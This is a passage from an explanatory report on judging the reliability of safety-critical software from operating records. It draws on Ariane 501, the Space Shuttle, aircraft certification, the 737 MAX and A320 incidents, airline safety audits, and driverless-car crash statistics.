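The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement and orientation. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One part aligned the system before launch and was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it this way more than ten years earlier so that a launch team could quickly restart a countdown halted in its last seconds. Launch teams had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it, presumably because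 they saw no reason to change software that worked well.

The failure took less than three seconds:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number that the alignment program calculated from this speed became unusually large.
2. The program tried to convert the number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be higher than 32,767.
3. The conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.
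4. The rocket could not switch to the backup unit, which had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier.
5. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

The engineers had designed the backup for random hardware failures, in which one unit breaks and the other keeps working. Both units ran the same software and received nearly the same measurements, so the backup offered no protection against this fault.

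The Board found that the number could not have reached the limit on Ariane 4. None of that rocket's flights had followed an Ariane 5 trajectory, so its record gave no upper bound for the new conditions. An assessor who believed that this conversion would never fail on Ariane 4 would have been right, but the same code was certain to fail on Ariane 5. A probability of perfection therefore applies to a program only under a given operational profile.

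The unit's earlier use on Ariane 4 also led to weaker tests. The developers first planned to connect real inertial units to their simulation of the whole flight. In 1992 they decided to simulate the units as well, partly because they considered them fully qualified. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested it under those conditions. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board accepted the technical arguments of 1992 as valid, but saw "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.

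The developers had considered this type of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor. They thought physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values low enough, but they were wrong about the variable that failed. The Board found no justification for the decision in the source code, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble noticing the assumption, let alone checking it against the new trajectory.

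In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency announced that it would turn off the alignment program after lift-off, keep the processor running after an error, and test the units with real trajectories. More broadly, the Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct, because it had found that the project assumed the opposite.

### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

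The Space Shuttle had completed 24 flights without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. For those 24 flights, the exact equation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 11.7% on the probability of losing a crew per flight.

NASA's managers thought the risk was far lower. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of Shuttle operations, later said the agency's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space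 Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The newspaper also cites a study from just after the accident that put the risk at 1 in 78.

Much later, NASA re-estimated the Shuttle's early risk using knowledge from 30 years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's latest risk model to the Shuttle as it had been at various dates. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces these results.

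| Estimate | Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| NASA before Challenger, according to O'Connor | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| Engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 79% |
| Study just after the accident | 1 in 78 | 73% |
| NASA's later estimate for the early flights | 1 in 10 | 8% |

The 24 flights could hardly settle the dispute between managers and engineers. Both groups expected a clean record, so getting one multiplied the odds in favor of the managers' estimate by only 1.27. Demonstrating a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

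If the later estimate is right, NASA was lucky to get through 24 flights without an accident. That record is also mild evidence that the estimate is too high, and a model built after two accidents may give too much weight to the dangers that caused them. But 1 in 10 is below the upper bound of 11.7%, so the record could not rule it out.

### Damage that managers took for reassurance

Feynman treated near failures as evidence of risk, alongside the number of successful flights. If the risk of disaster had been 1 in 100,000, almost every flight would have been trouble-free. A much higher risk should produce near failures long before a disaster, and NASA had seen many.

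On several Space Shuttle flights, hot gas eroded or blew past the O-rings that sealed the joints between segments of the solid rocket boosters. On one flight in 1985, a ring eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three.

Engineers normally use "safety factor" to mean that a structure could carry several times its expected load without damage. The designers had not intended the rings to erode, so any erosion meant that the joint was not working as they expected. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out its being three times worse on the next flight. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but the measurements behind it ranged from half to twice the predicted value.

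Participants in the near-miss experiments made a similar mistake, but NASA's lasted for years. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first did not see the booster joint as a problem, then did not fix it, and eventually accepted the risk.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the people who decided to launch Challenger did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings. They also did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its engineers still objected. Engineers had found the O-ring damage, but the finding did not reach the people approving the launch, so detection sensitivity has to cover the whole route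 from an event to the person who makes the decision.

The Shuttle's main engines had no recorded failures because NASA counted a turbine blade as failed only if it had broken completely. Inspectors had found cracks in blades, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would have counted as failures. The argument was that cracks grow slowly, so inspections between flights would catch them in time. Feynman allowed that this might be true, but the evidence was thin. Three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken.

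NASA had also relaxed its limit on operating time. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run for twice the permitted time without failure. For some blades, the limit became 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. The previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds, so those cracks could have started well before the limit.

### Risk that changes during a clean run

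A flight makes the next one safer only if engineers learn something from it and act on it, although they often assume that a system becomes safer with every flight. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. The big improvements came after the two accidents.

The redesign after Challenger cut the estimated risk by about 40%. The Shuttle then flew 87 times without a loss, until Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Partway through this run, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the external tank. More debris struck the Shuttle during launch, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimated risk rose by about 80%. The record of successful flights kept improving during this time, so the debris damage found on Shuttles after they returned was much better evidence of the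 change in risk.

A risk analysis at the time would also have missed most of the danger. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the historical risk as if the two accidents had never happened, and compared the result with the full estimate. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis could have found. This figure depends on the same hindsight model, but it suggests an assessor of a new and complex system should add a large margin for dangers nobody has identified.

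### The Autonomous Sciencecraft

AI software can also control a spacecraft for years. The Autonomous Sciencecraft ran on Earth Observing One, a NASA imaging satellite. The software analyzed images on board and changed its plans to take more pictures of interesting events. NASA planned it as a six-month demonstration in 2004, but it worked so well that it served as the mission's main operations software until 2017.

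According to Chien, who helped to develop it, the software had more than 100,000 lines of code. The developers reviewed over 80 ways in which wrong operation could harm the satellite, and made several layers enforce the safety rules:

- the procedures of the operators on the ground
- the planner on board
- the executive that carried out the plans
- the satellite's basic flight software
- the hardware

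In a hypothetical example, five independent layers that each stopped nine out of ten harmful commands would let only one in 100,000 through. The real layers were not fully independent, because the developers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's specifications. A wrong limit in a specification would have weakened both layers.

The software did have anomalies. Chien attributes most of them to systems engineering, or how the parts of the system worked together, rather than to basic programming errors such as misused memory. The Ariane failure was similar in that the inertial unit shut down as its specification required.

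This software is very unlikely to have been free of faults. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per 1,000 lines for the Shuttle's flight software, which NASA had checked unusually thoroughly. At that rate, 100,000 lines would contain about ten defects. If defects are scattered at random, the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. The satellite's long life is therefore better evidence for the reliability of the software, safeguards and operators together than for that of the AI software alone.

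The record is limited evidence even about the whole arrangement. About 13 years without losing the satellite are consistent with a loss rate as high as one every 4.3 years, which would mean an 11% chance of loss in another six months. An auditor would learn more from records of the commands that one layer let through and another blocked. Each is a near miss, which, unlike a loss, can happen many times on a single satellite.

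### How NASA checks software for Mars rovers

Engineers cannot test a rover on Mars before launch, so they combine several partial checks. AEGIS is a program that selects rocks for a rover's instruments to examine, and NASA has used it on three rover missions. Before each mission, developers tested it on equipment ranging from workstations to a full rover on Earth. They also reviewed the code by hand and ran static analyzers.

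The Curiosity rover's flight software runs many threads at once, so it could contain the kind of error that stopped Remote Agent. Engineers used SPIN to look for such errors in its critical parts. They also ran four static analyzers and generated some of the code automatically from higher-level descriptions.

For the Perseverance rover, NASA developed an onboard planner of about 56,000 lines of code that would control most activities, including when the rover sleeps and wakes. NASA aimed to start using it in 2023. A mistake in this planner could matter more than a poor choice of rock to study, because it could affect every other activity. Besides the usual tests and reviews, the developers ran the planner on about a year of data from the rover's operation.

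Replaying real operations is a good way to test software under a realistic operational profile, but it covers only what the rover has already done. A Martian year lasts 687 Earth days, so one Earth year of data misses almost half of the seasonal cycle. The rover will also drive onto new terrain, much as Ariane's software moved to a new trajectory. Chien says static analyzers were the only formal method used on this planner, and that testing and reviews made up most of the checking in every project he describes.

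### How often such faults occur

These cases explain how faults can stay hidden, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. NASA and the European Space Agency investigated these failures because they were spectacular or costly, whereas nobody sets up an inquiry when reused software works on a new rocket. We can also learn little about a system's failure rate from a single case. One deadlock in about 26 hours of flight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from one every 5 hours to one every 1,000 hours.

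Estimating a failure rate requires counting successes as well as failures. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about one in 11. For the vehicles they studied, the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers repaired the causes of earlier failures. Their smooth curve for this decline is only an approximation, since the Shuttle's risk fell in steps and sometimes rose.

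The launch data also show that reusing an old design can make a rocket more reliable, although Ariane 501 might suggest otherwise. The American rocket Thor failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year. Engineers then developed the Delta rocket from it and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. By Delta's first flight, they had removed most of the faults behind Thor's early failures.

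## Evidence from aircraft certification and airline operation

Airliners provide far more operating experience than rockets. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) reported 40.6 million airline flights in 2024, with seven fatal accidents. Regulators nevertheless approve the software in a new airliner before it has any record in service, and airlines with no accidents still look for other evidence of danger.

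### Where one in a billion comes from

The US and European authorities set a maximum probability for each kind of failure according to how much harm it could do. The table gives the limits from the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | About 10^-3 |
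| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

The last figure goes back to the British authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in 10 million hours. Analyzing every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, or 10^-9 per hour.

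The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The 10% risk given earlier for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is the risk from one type of failure. With 100 types, all at exactly the limit, the expected loss for the same fleet over the same period would be about ten aircraft.

Approval requires more than meeting the number. The design must not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and a calculated probability of 10^-9 doesn't count if experience indicates the failure can happen. The FAA also accepts numerical probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards. Engineers can measure how often a type of pump wears out, but they have no comparable rate for design mistakes. The guidance classes such mistakes as errors, which may cause failures but are not themselves failures.

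### How regulators approve software

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states of a system and the other systems connected to it. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour from operation alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. The agency instead relies on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code.

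For software, this work follows DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in December 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also accepts it, under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The standard has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. They must also trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and for many objectives someone other than the author must do the checking.

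Level A also requires tests to show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose that software deploys an aircraft's ground spoilers if the wheels are turning and there is weight on the left or the right landing gear. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four are enough:

| Wheels turning | Weight on left | Weight on right | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
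| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in the left gear, and the last two only in the right gear. This kind of test finds wrong or unused logic, but it can't find a condition that the designers mistakenly left out unless a test based on the requirements exposes the gap.

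DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any of its software levels. Assessors who calculate a catastrophic failure probability of 10^-9 for an aircraft system normally add up the probabilities of hardware failures and accept the software because its developers followed the standard's process.

### Credit for past service

Sometimes a company wants to use software that its makers did not develop under DO-178C, such as a commercial operating system. The standard allows an operating record to stand in for some of the missing objectives. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, a study by the avionics maker Thales for the FAA, set out the conditions:

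- The applicant and the authority agree on which data will count.
- The maker kept control of the software's versions throughout, and an analysis shows whether each change makes the earlier hours irrelevant.
- The method of counting hours or uses was accurate and complete.
- The earlier use exercised the same functions in all operating modes, with the relevant combinations of inputs.
- Code that was inactive in the earlier use will stay inactive in the new one.
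- The problem reports are complete, and the applicant can explain any rising trend.

These conditions closely match the assumptions behind the rule of three: a constant version, a constant operational profile and complete records. However, the applicant has to supply evidence for each condition rather than assume it.

Guidelines require much less operating time than it would take to demonstrate the safety targets. For ready-made electronic components at the highest level, one of EASA's options is two years of use and over a million hours in aircraft and other safety-related equipment. A million hours without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 333,000 hours, which is 3,000 times too high to demonstrate 10^-9 per hour. A European guideline for air traffic software requires one year, or 8,760 hours, at its second-highest level, which supports a bound of one failure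 in 2,920 hours. At the highest level, the guideline does not accept service history. Past service in these schemes can only supplement other evidence.

Even that is hard in practice. Mutuel and colleagues drew up decision diagrams for checking whether a service record qualifies for credit, and found that most paths end with the applicant discarding the record. They thought such records might be useful mainly for level D software, where a failure has only minor effects. Airlines often send failure data to manufacturers in monthly batches, without the detail needed to reconstruct what the software was doing. A manufacturer that hopes to claim credit later would have to design the record-keeping before the software enters service.

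The FAA accepts service history more readily for whole systems whose failure would be "major". It usually accepts a satisfactory history of similar equipment if the applicant lists the differences and explains why the history still applies. The Ariane 5 project failed to make this comparison when it reused its inertial units. Where a failure would be catastrophic, the agency may accept experience with very simple, conventional equipment used in closely similar conditions. Complex systems must be similar in every relevant respect, and the applicant must show that the original design complied with the rules.

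### Whether the good record answers the critics

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini objected to this approach from the start. They paraphrased DO-178B, the earlier version of the standard, as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, resorting to "some other, insufficient method of certification". Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled 20 years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that some people had called this paraphrase a caricature.

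They agree that good development practices are a reasonable way to get good software. But they complain, as Strigini had earlier with Bertolino, that nobody collects data on how well the practices work, such as how often a property that developers have "proved" turns out to be false. They see careful development as evidence for a probability that the software is perfect, and think a standard that ties it to a failure rate confuses this with a different claim.

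The fact that nobody can demonstrate 10^-9 doesn't make it right to certify software without such a demonstration, although defenders of the standard have argued that it does. If the evidence is too weak for the claim, a regulator could instead set a weaker target openly, limit the system's use at first, or refuse approval.

A better reply is that certified software has performed well. Daniels and Tudor make this argument, and the FAA justifies keeping its numbers unchanged since Concorde by saying that safety in service remains acceptable. Airliners use a lot of software, and very few fatal accidents have resulted from a program that violated its specification. If certification routinely let through faults that destroy aircraft, the accident record would be much worse.

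How much this supports the next program depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose that 100 programs (an invented number) had passed level A and that none had caused a catastrophe in its entire service life. If each program is one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of such programs that would cause one. That would be a useful starting belief, much better founded than a guess, but it assumes that the next program resembles the last hundred, and it is far from showing that a particular program fails less than once in a billion hours.

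The record also covers the whole aircraft, whose backup systems and two pilots may have corrected software failures before they did any harm. It depends, too, on which failures are attributed to software. In the Boeing 737 MAX, discussed below, software contributed to two crashes while doing what its specification required. Someone who counts only departures from the specification could still give that software a clean record.

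### A counter that runs out after 248 days

In 2015, Boeing told the FAA about a fault in the generator control units of its 787. A counter in their software overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If maintenance staff switched on all four main units at the same time, all four would later shut down together, in any phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all its alternating current, and the pilots could lose control, according to the FAA's directive in the Federal Register (2015).

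The FAA did not explain the number 248. A user in the forum thread *Boeing 787 integer overflow bug* (2015) suggested a signed 32-bit counter that goes up 100 times a second. Such a counter can hold values just below 2^31, so it would overflow after

2^31 / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds, or about 248.6 days

The match is close enough to make this a likely explanation.

No number of shorter runs could have revealed the fault. Suppose 250 aircraft fly for three years and mechanics switch each one off completely once a month. The fleet accumulates 6.6 million hours without this failure, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 2.2 million hours. Yet any aircraft left on for 5,965 hours will certainly fail. A month-long run is certain to succeed whether or not the counter has the fault, so by Bayes' theorem even a million such runs leave the odds of a fault unchanged.

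Redundancy didn't help either, because the four units, like the two on Ariane 5, ran the same software, and their counters could start together.

Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. The directive does not describe the test, but a tester who can set the counter to just below its limit doesn't need to wait eight months. An engineer who looked through the code for every quantity that only increases, and calculated when each would reach its limit, would also find the fault. Both methods require some idea of how the system might fail, which people can't get from a count of successful hours.

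The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the 787's power at least every 120 days, at an estimated labor cost of $85 each time. If mechanics missed one shutdown, the aircraft would still be powered for only 240 days before the next. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required airlines to install new software. Until then, the 787 could fly safely with a known fault. Its clean record in that period was evidence that airlines followed the maintenance rule, and an operator who used the same software without the rule would have been in danger.

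### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months before its first fatal accident. By Boeing's figures, airlines flew it for about 118,000 hours in the first year. With no crash in that time, the upper bound on its crash rate was one per 39,000 hours, about 25,000 times the limit for a single type of catastrophic failure. So the clean record was no reason to think that the aircraft met its target, though nobody in certification had claimed otherwise.

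On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) describes the role of a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose's angle was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. On Flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

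Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic, because it wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. That classification allowed a design to depend on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had not included the false sensor reading, which also sets off several other warnings and makes the situation much more confusing for pilots.

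The day before the crash, another crew had the same failure in the same aircraft. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. The crew switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail surface and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report mentioned some of the warnings but left out the stall warning and the use of the cutoff switches, so the mechanics did not know how serious the problem had been. Because the flight arrived safely, any record based on accidents would count it as a success.

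After the crash, the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). The agency had warned pilots and told them how to respond, and it allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

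Even the estimate of 15 crashes was probably too low. Over a fleet life of 30 to 45 years, it means an average of one crash every two or three years. The second crash came 132 days after the first, and at that average rate the chance of one so soon was at most about one in six. The fleet of 2018 was also many times smaller than the one Boeing expected to build, so the estimate implied a chance more like a few percent. One crash is weak evidence about a rate, but the estimate also depended on how often pilots would respond correctly, and the FAA now says it is not currently feasible to put a probability on crew errors in a design assessment.

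Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. Congress also changed the law, and in its 2024 guidance the FAA asks applicants to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

### The Airbus A320 and its new software

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

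JetBlue traced the event to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. On November 28, Airbus warned operators that ELACs with software version L104 were vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the computers could move the elevators so far that the aircraft's structure might fail. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes*. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before each aircraft's next passenger flight. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service, according to *Single Event Upset* by SIDC, a Belgian center that monitors solar activity.

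Airbus responded by returning to an earlier version, L103+. An engineer in the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* was baffled that the developers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. An article for the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) adds that the upset came surprisingly soon after the new version's release. The A320 has been in service since 1988, but a directive on the Department of Transportation website lists L80, L81, L83 and L91 as earlier ELAC versions, so most of the aircraft's operating record is evidence about earlier software.

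The cause is less certain than the recall suggested. In January 2026, the NTSB reported that Airbus had identified a concern with the software design as a possible contributing factor. The board had the computers examined in France and was still investigating. SIDC thinks a high-energy particle most likely changed a bit in the computer's memory. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, places the event at a probable switch from one ELAC to the other and does not mention radiation.

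Lawyers for three passengers have used this difference in a lawsuit against JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that they also allege JetBlue knew of a recurring problem. No court has tested that allegation. Both explanations can be true, because corrupted data might have caused one computer to hand control to the other.

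Withdrawing the software before anyone had established the cause was still sensible. Going back to L103+ was quick for most aircraft, and keeping the newer software in service could have led to the loss of an airliner. Waiting for a second event would have repeated the risk regulators took when they let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

The NTSB classifies the flight as an incident because under international definitions an accident requires a death, a serious injury or substantial damage, and this event had none of them. An airline could therefore have kept a perfect accident record despite having the failure that grounded half of the world's A320s for repairs. Early notices also undercounted the injured. They listed 10 people, and the later count was 22.

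### How airlines look behind a clean accident record

An airline can learn little about its own safety from its accident record, because accidents are so rare. At the 2024 rate of one fatal accident per 5.8 million flights, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect one every 58 years. If it were five times as dangerous as average, it would still have a 42% chance of getting through ten years without one. Airlines therefore collect evidence about much more frequent events.

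**Flight-data monitoring** uses a program to search the measurements an aircraft already records for values outside set limits, such as a high rate of descent close to the ground. International standards have required this for larger airliners since 2005, although it is voluntary in the United States. The monitoring covers nearly every flight and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It can reveal dangerous habits. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots continue to a landing in about 97% of approaches that are too fast, too high or otherwise unstable, even though the rules call for another attempt. Almost all of these landings go well, which makes the next crew more likely to do the same.

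The program finds only events that somebody has set a limit for, and it can't show why they happened. A crew that misunderstood an instruction but flew smoothly leaves nothing unusual in the data.

**Confidential reporting** can supply the reasons. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood when an approach clearance allowed them to descend, and 92 people died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA then set up a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

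The number of reports is a poor measure of risk. It rises when people become more willing to submit them, and a decline may mean people have stopped trusting the reporting system. People also can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

**The Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)** fills part of this gap by sending observers along on normal flights. Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed it with airlines in the 1990s, and the International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual in 2002. An audit works as follows:

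1. Management and the pilots' representatives agree on the rules, including that nobody will use the results to punish a crew.
2. The airline trains observers, often its own pilots, to record events in the same way.
3. An observer asks the crew for permission and rides in the cockpit on a scheduled flight.
4. The observer notes threats from outside, such as bad weather, the crew's errors, and how the crew handled both, without recording names.
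5. Pilots and analysts go through the records together and remove events that don't meet the definitions.
6. The airline chooses a few problems to work on, and tells its pilots what the audit found.

Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect summarized more than 4,500 such observations in *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006). Crews made at least one error on about 80% of flights and averaged about three errors per flight. Around a quarter of the errors led to another error or to an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong speed or altitude that reduces the safety margin. About a third of all flights entered such a state.

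If pilots make three errors per flight, then at 2024 accident rates they make about 2.6 million errors for every accident and about 17 million for every fatal accident. The ratios were lower at the time of the audits because accidents were more common, but pilots still made millions of errors for every fatal accident. A flight without an accident is therefore almost no evidence that the pilots made no errors.

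An audit of 300 flights would find about 900 errors and 100 flights with an undesired state, while the expected number of accidents is about 0.0003. If the airline changed its training, it could repeat the audit and see within months whether errors had become less frequent, a difference that might not appear in the accident record for decades.

The audit probably undercounts errors, because pilots may be more careful when an observer is in the cockpit. Observers also notice a switch in the wrong position more easily than a pilot's mistaken belief. More importantly, nobody has a reliable formula for estimating accidents from errors. Most errors are trivial, and an airline could halve their number without preventing any of the few that cause deaths. The results are most useful for finding out which defenses crews rely on and which of those are weakening.

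| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-data monitoring | Nearly every flight | Reasons, and events for which nobody set a limit |
| Confidential reporting | Events that someone noticed and chose to report | Unnoticed errors and the true frequency of events |
| LOSA | A sample of normal flights, including those without any problem | Rare events, and behavior that changes under observation |

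Each method misses different things, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a good result from one. If an airline's flight data contain hundreds of unstable approaches but its reporting system receives no reports of them, the reporting system is failing to detect them.

### Rules for functions based on machine learning

DO-178C assumes that developers write down what the software should do and can trace each piece of code to a requirement. But a neural network that recognizes runways learns its behavior from example images. Its code performs mostly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a few tests can execute all of it. An assessor would therefore learn almost nothing from complete code coverage about whether the network recognizes a wet runway at dusk.

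At the start of 2026, neither Europe nor the United States had binding certification rules written for machine learning in aircraft, so applicants had to agree on an approach with the authority for each project. Europe had more detailed plans. EASA published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work together with them, and proposed formal specifications for consultation in November 2025. Industry committees in the US and Europe were also working on a joint standard.

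EASA's 2024 guidance asks for a good deal besides test results and service history:

- a precise description of the conditions in which the system may operate, such as ranges of light, weather and distance
- evidence that the training and test data are correct and cover those conditions
- records of how developers trained the system and chose between versions
- an argument that it will perform about as well on new inputs as on the test data, and that small disturbances won't upset it
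- monitoring in operation that detects inputs outside the approved conditions
- explanations that the people using it can understand, and recorded data for investigating its behavior later

The description of operating conditions addresses a weakness of most clean records, because an assessor can compare the system's exposure with the description and find conditions the system has hardly met. But the description normally gives only the limits of those conditions, and an assessor also needs to know how often each occurs to estimate a failure rate.

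The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and contains no detailed requirements. It proposes starting with uses where a failure would do little harm and gaining experience before moving on to more critical ones. It also separates "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. Developers can test and approve a learned system as a fixed version, much like other software. If a system changes after every flight, its operating record comes from earlier versions, so the applicant would need evidence that the learning process cannot make the system unsafe.

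## Crash statistics of driverless fleets

Unlike airlines, fleets of driverless taxis have enough crashes, most of them minor, for researchers to estimate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. The comparison requires a count of the fleet's crashes, the miles it drove, a human crash rate for similar roads, and an adjustment for unreported human crashes. Nearly all the evidence is about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage.

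### What companies have to report

The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to file since 2021. The order applies to vehicles with more automation than a single aid such as adaptive cruise control. Companies must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact, even if the system handed over control just before it.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order at first covered almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. On June 16, 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold to roughly the level at which human drivers must call the police, so a drop in reports after that date is not evidence that the cars drove better.

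NHTSA wanted the reports mainly for finding defects. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data collected to monitor companies can be accurate and still not support a comparison between them. The paper contains no new measurements, but the federal counts illustrate its point. From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo had 89 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, Cruise had 50, and Zoox had 10. Waymo looks worst, but the order does not require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the other two.

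Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes and often redact parts of them. NHTSA can investigate a report it doubts, but it depends on companies to be candid. Cruise, for example, failed to fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

Even so, mandatory reports are far better than news coverage, which is the main source for most other kinds of AI system. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. They used each source separately to sort 85 months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement,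 was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

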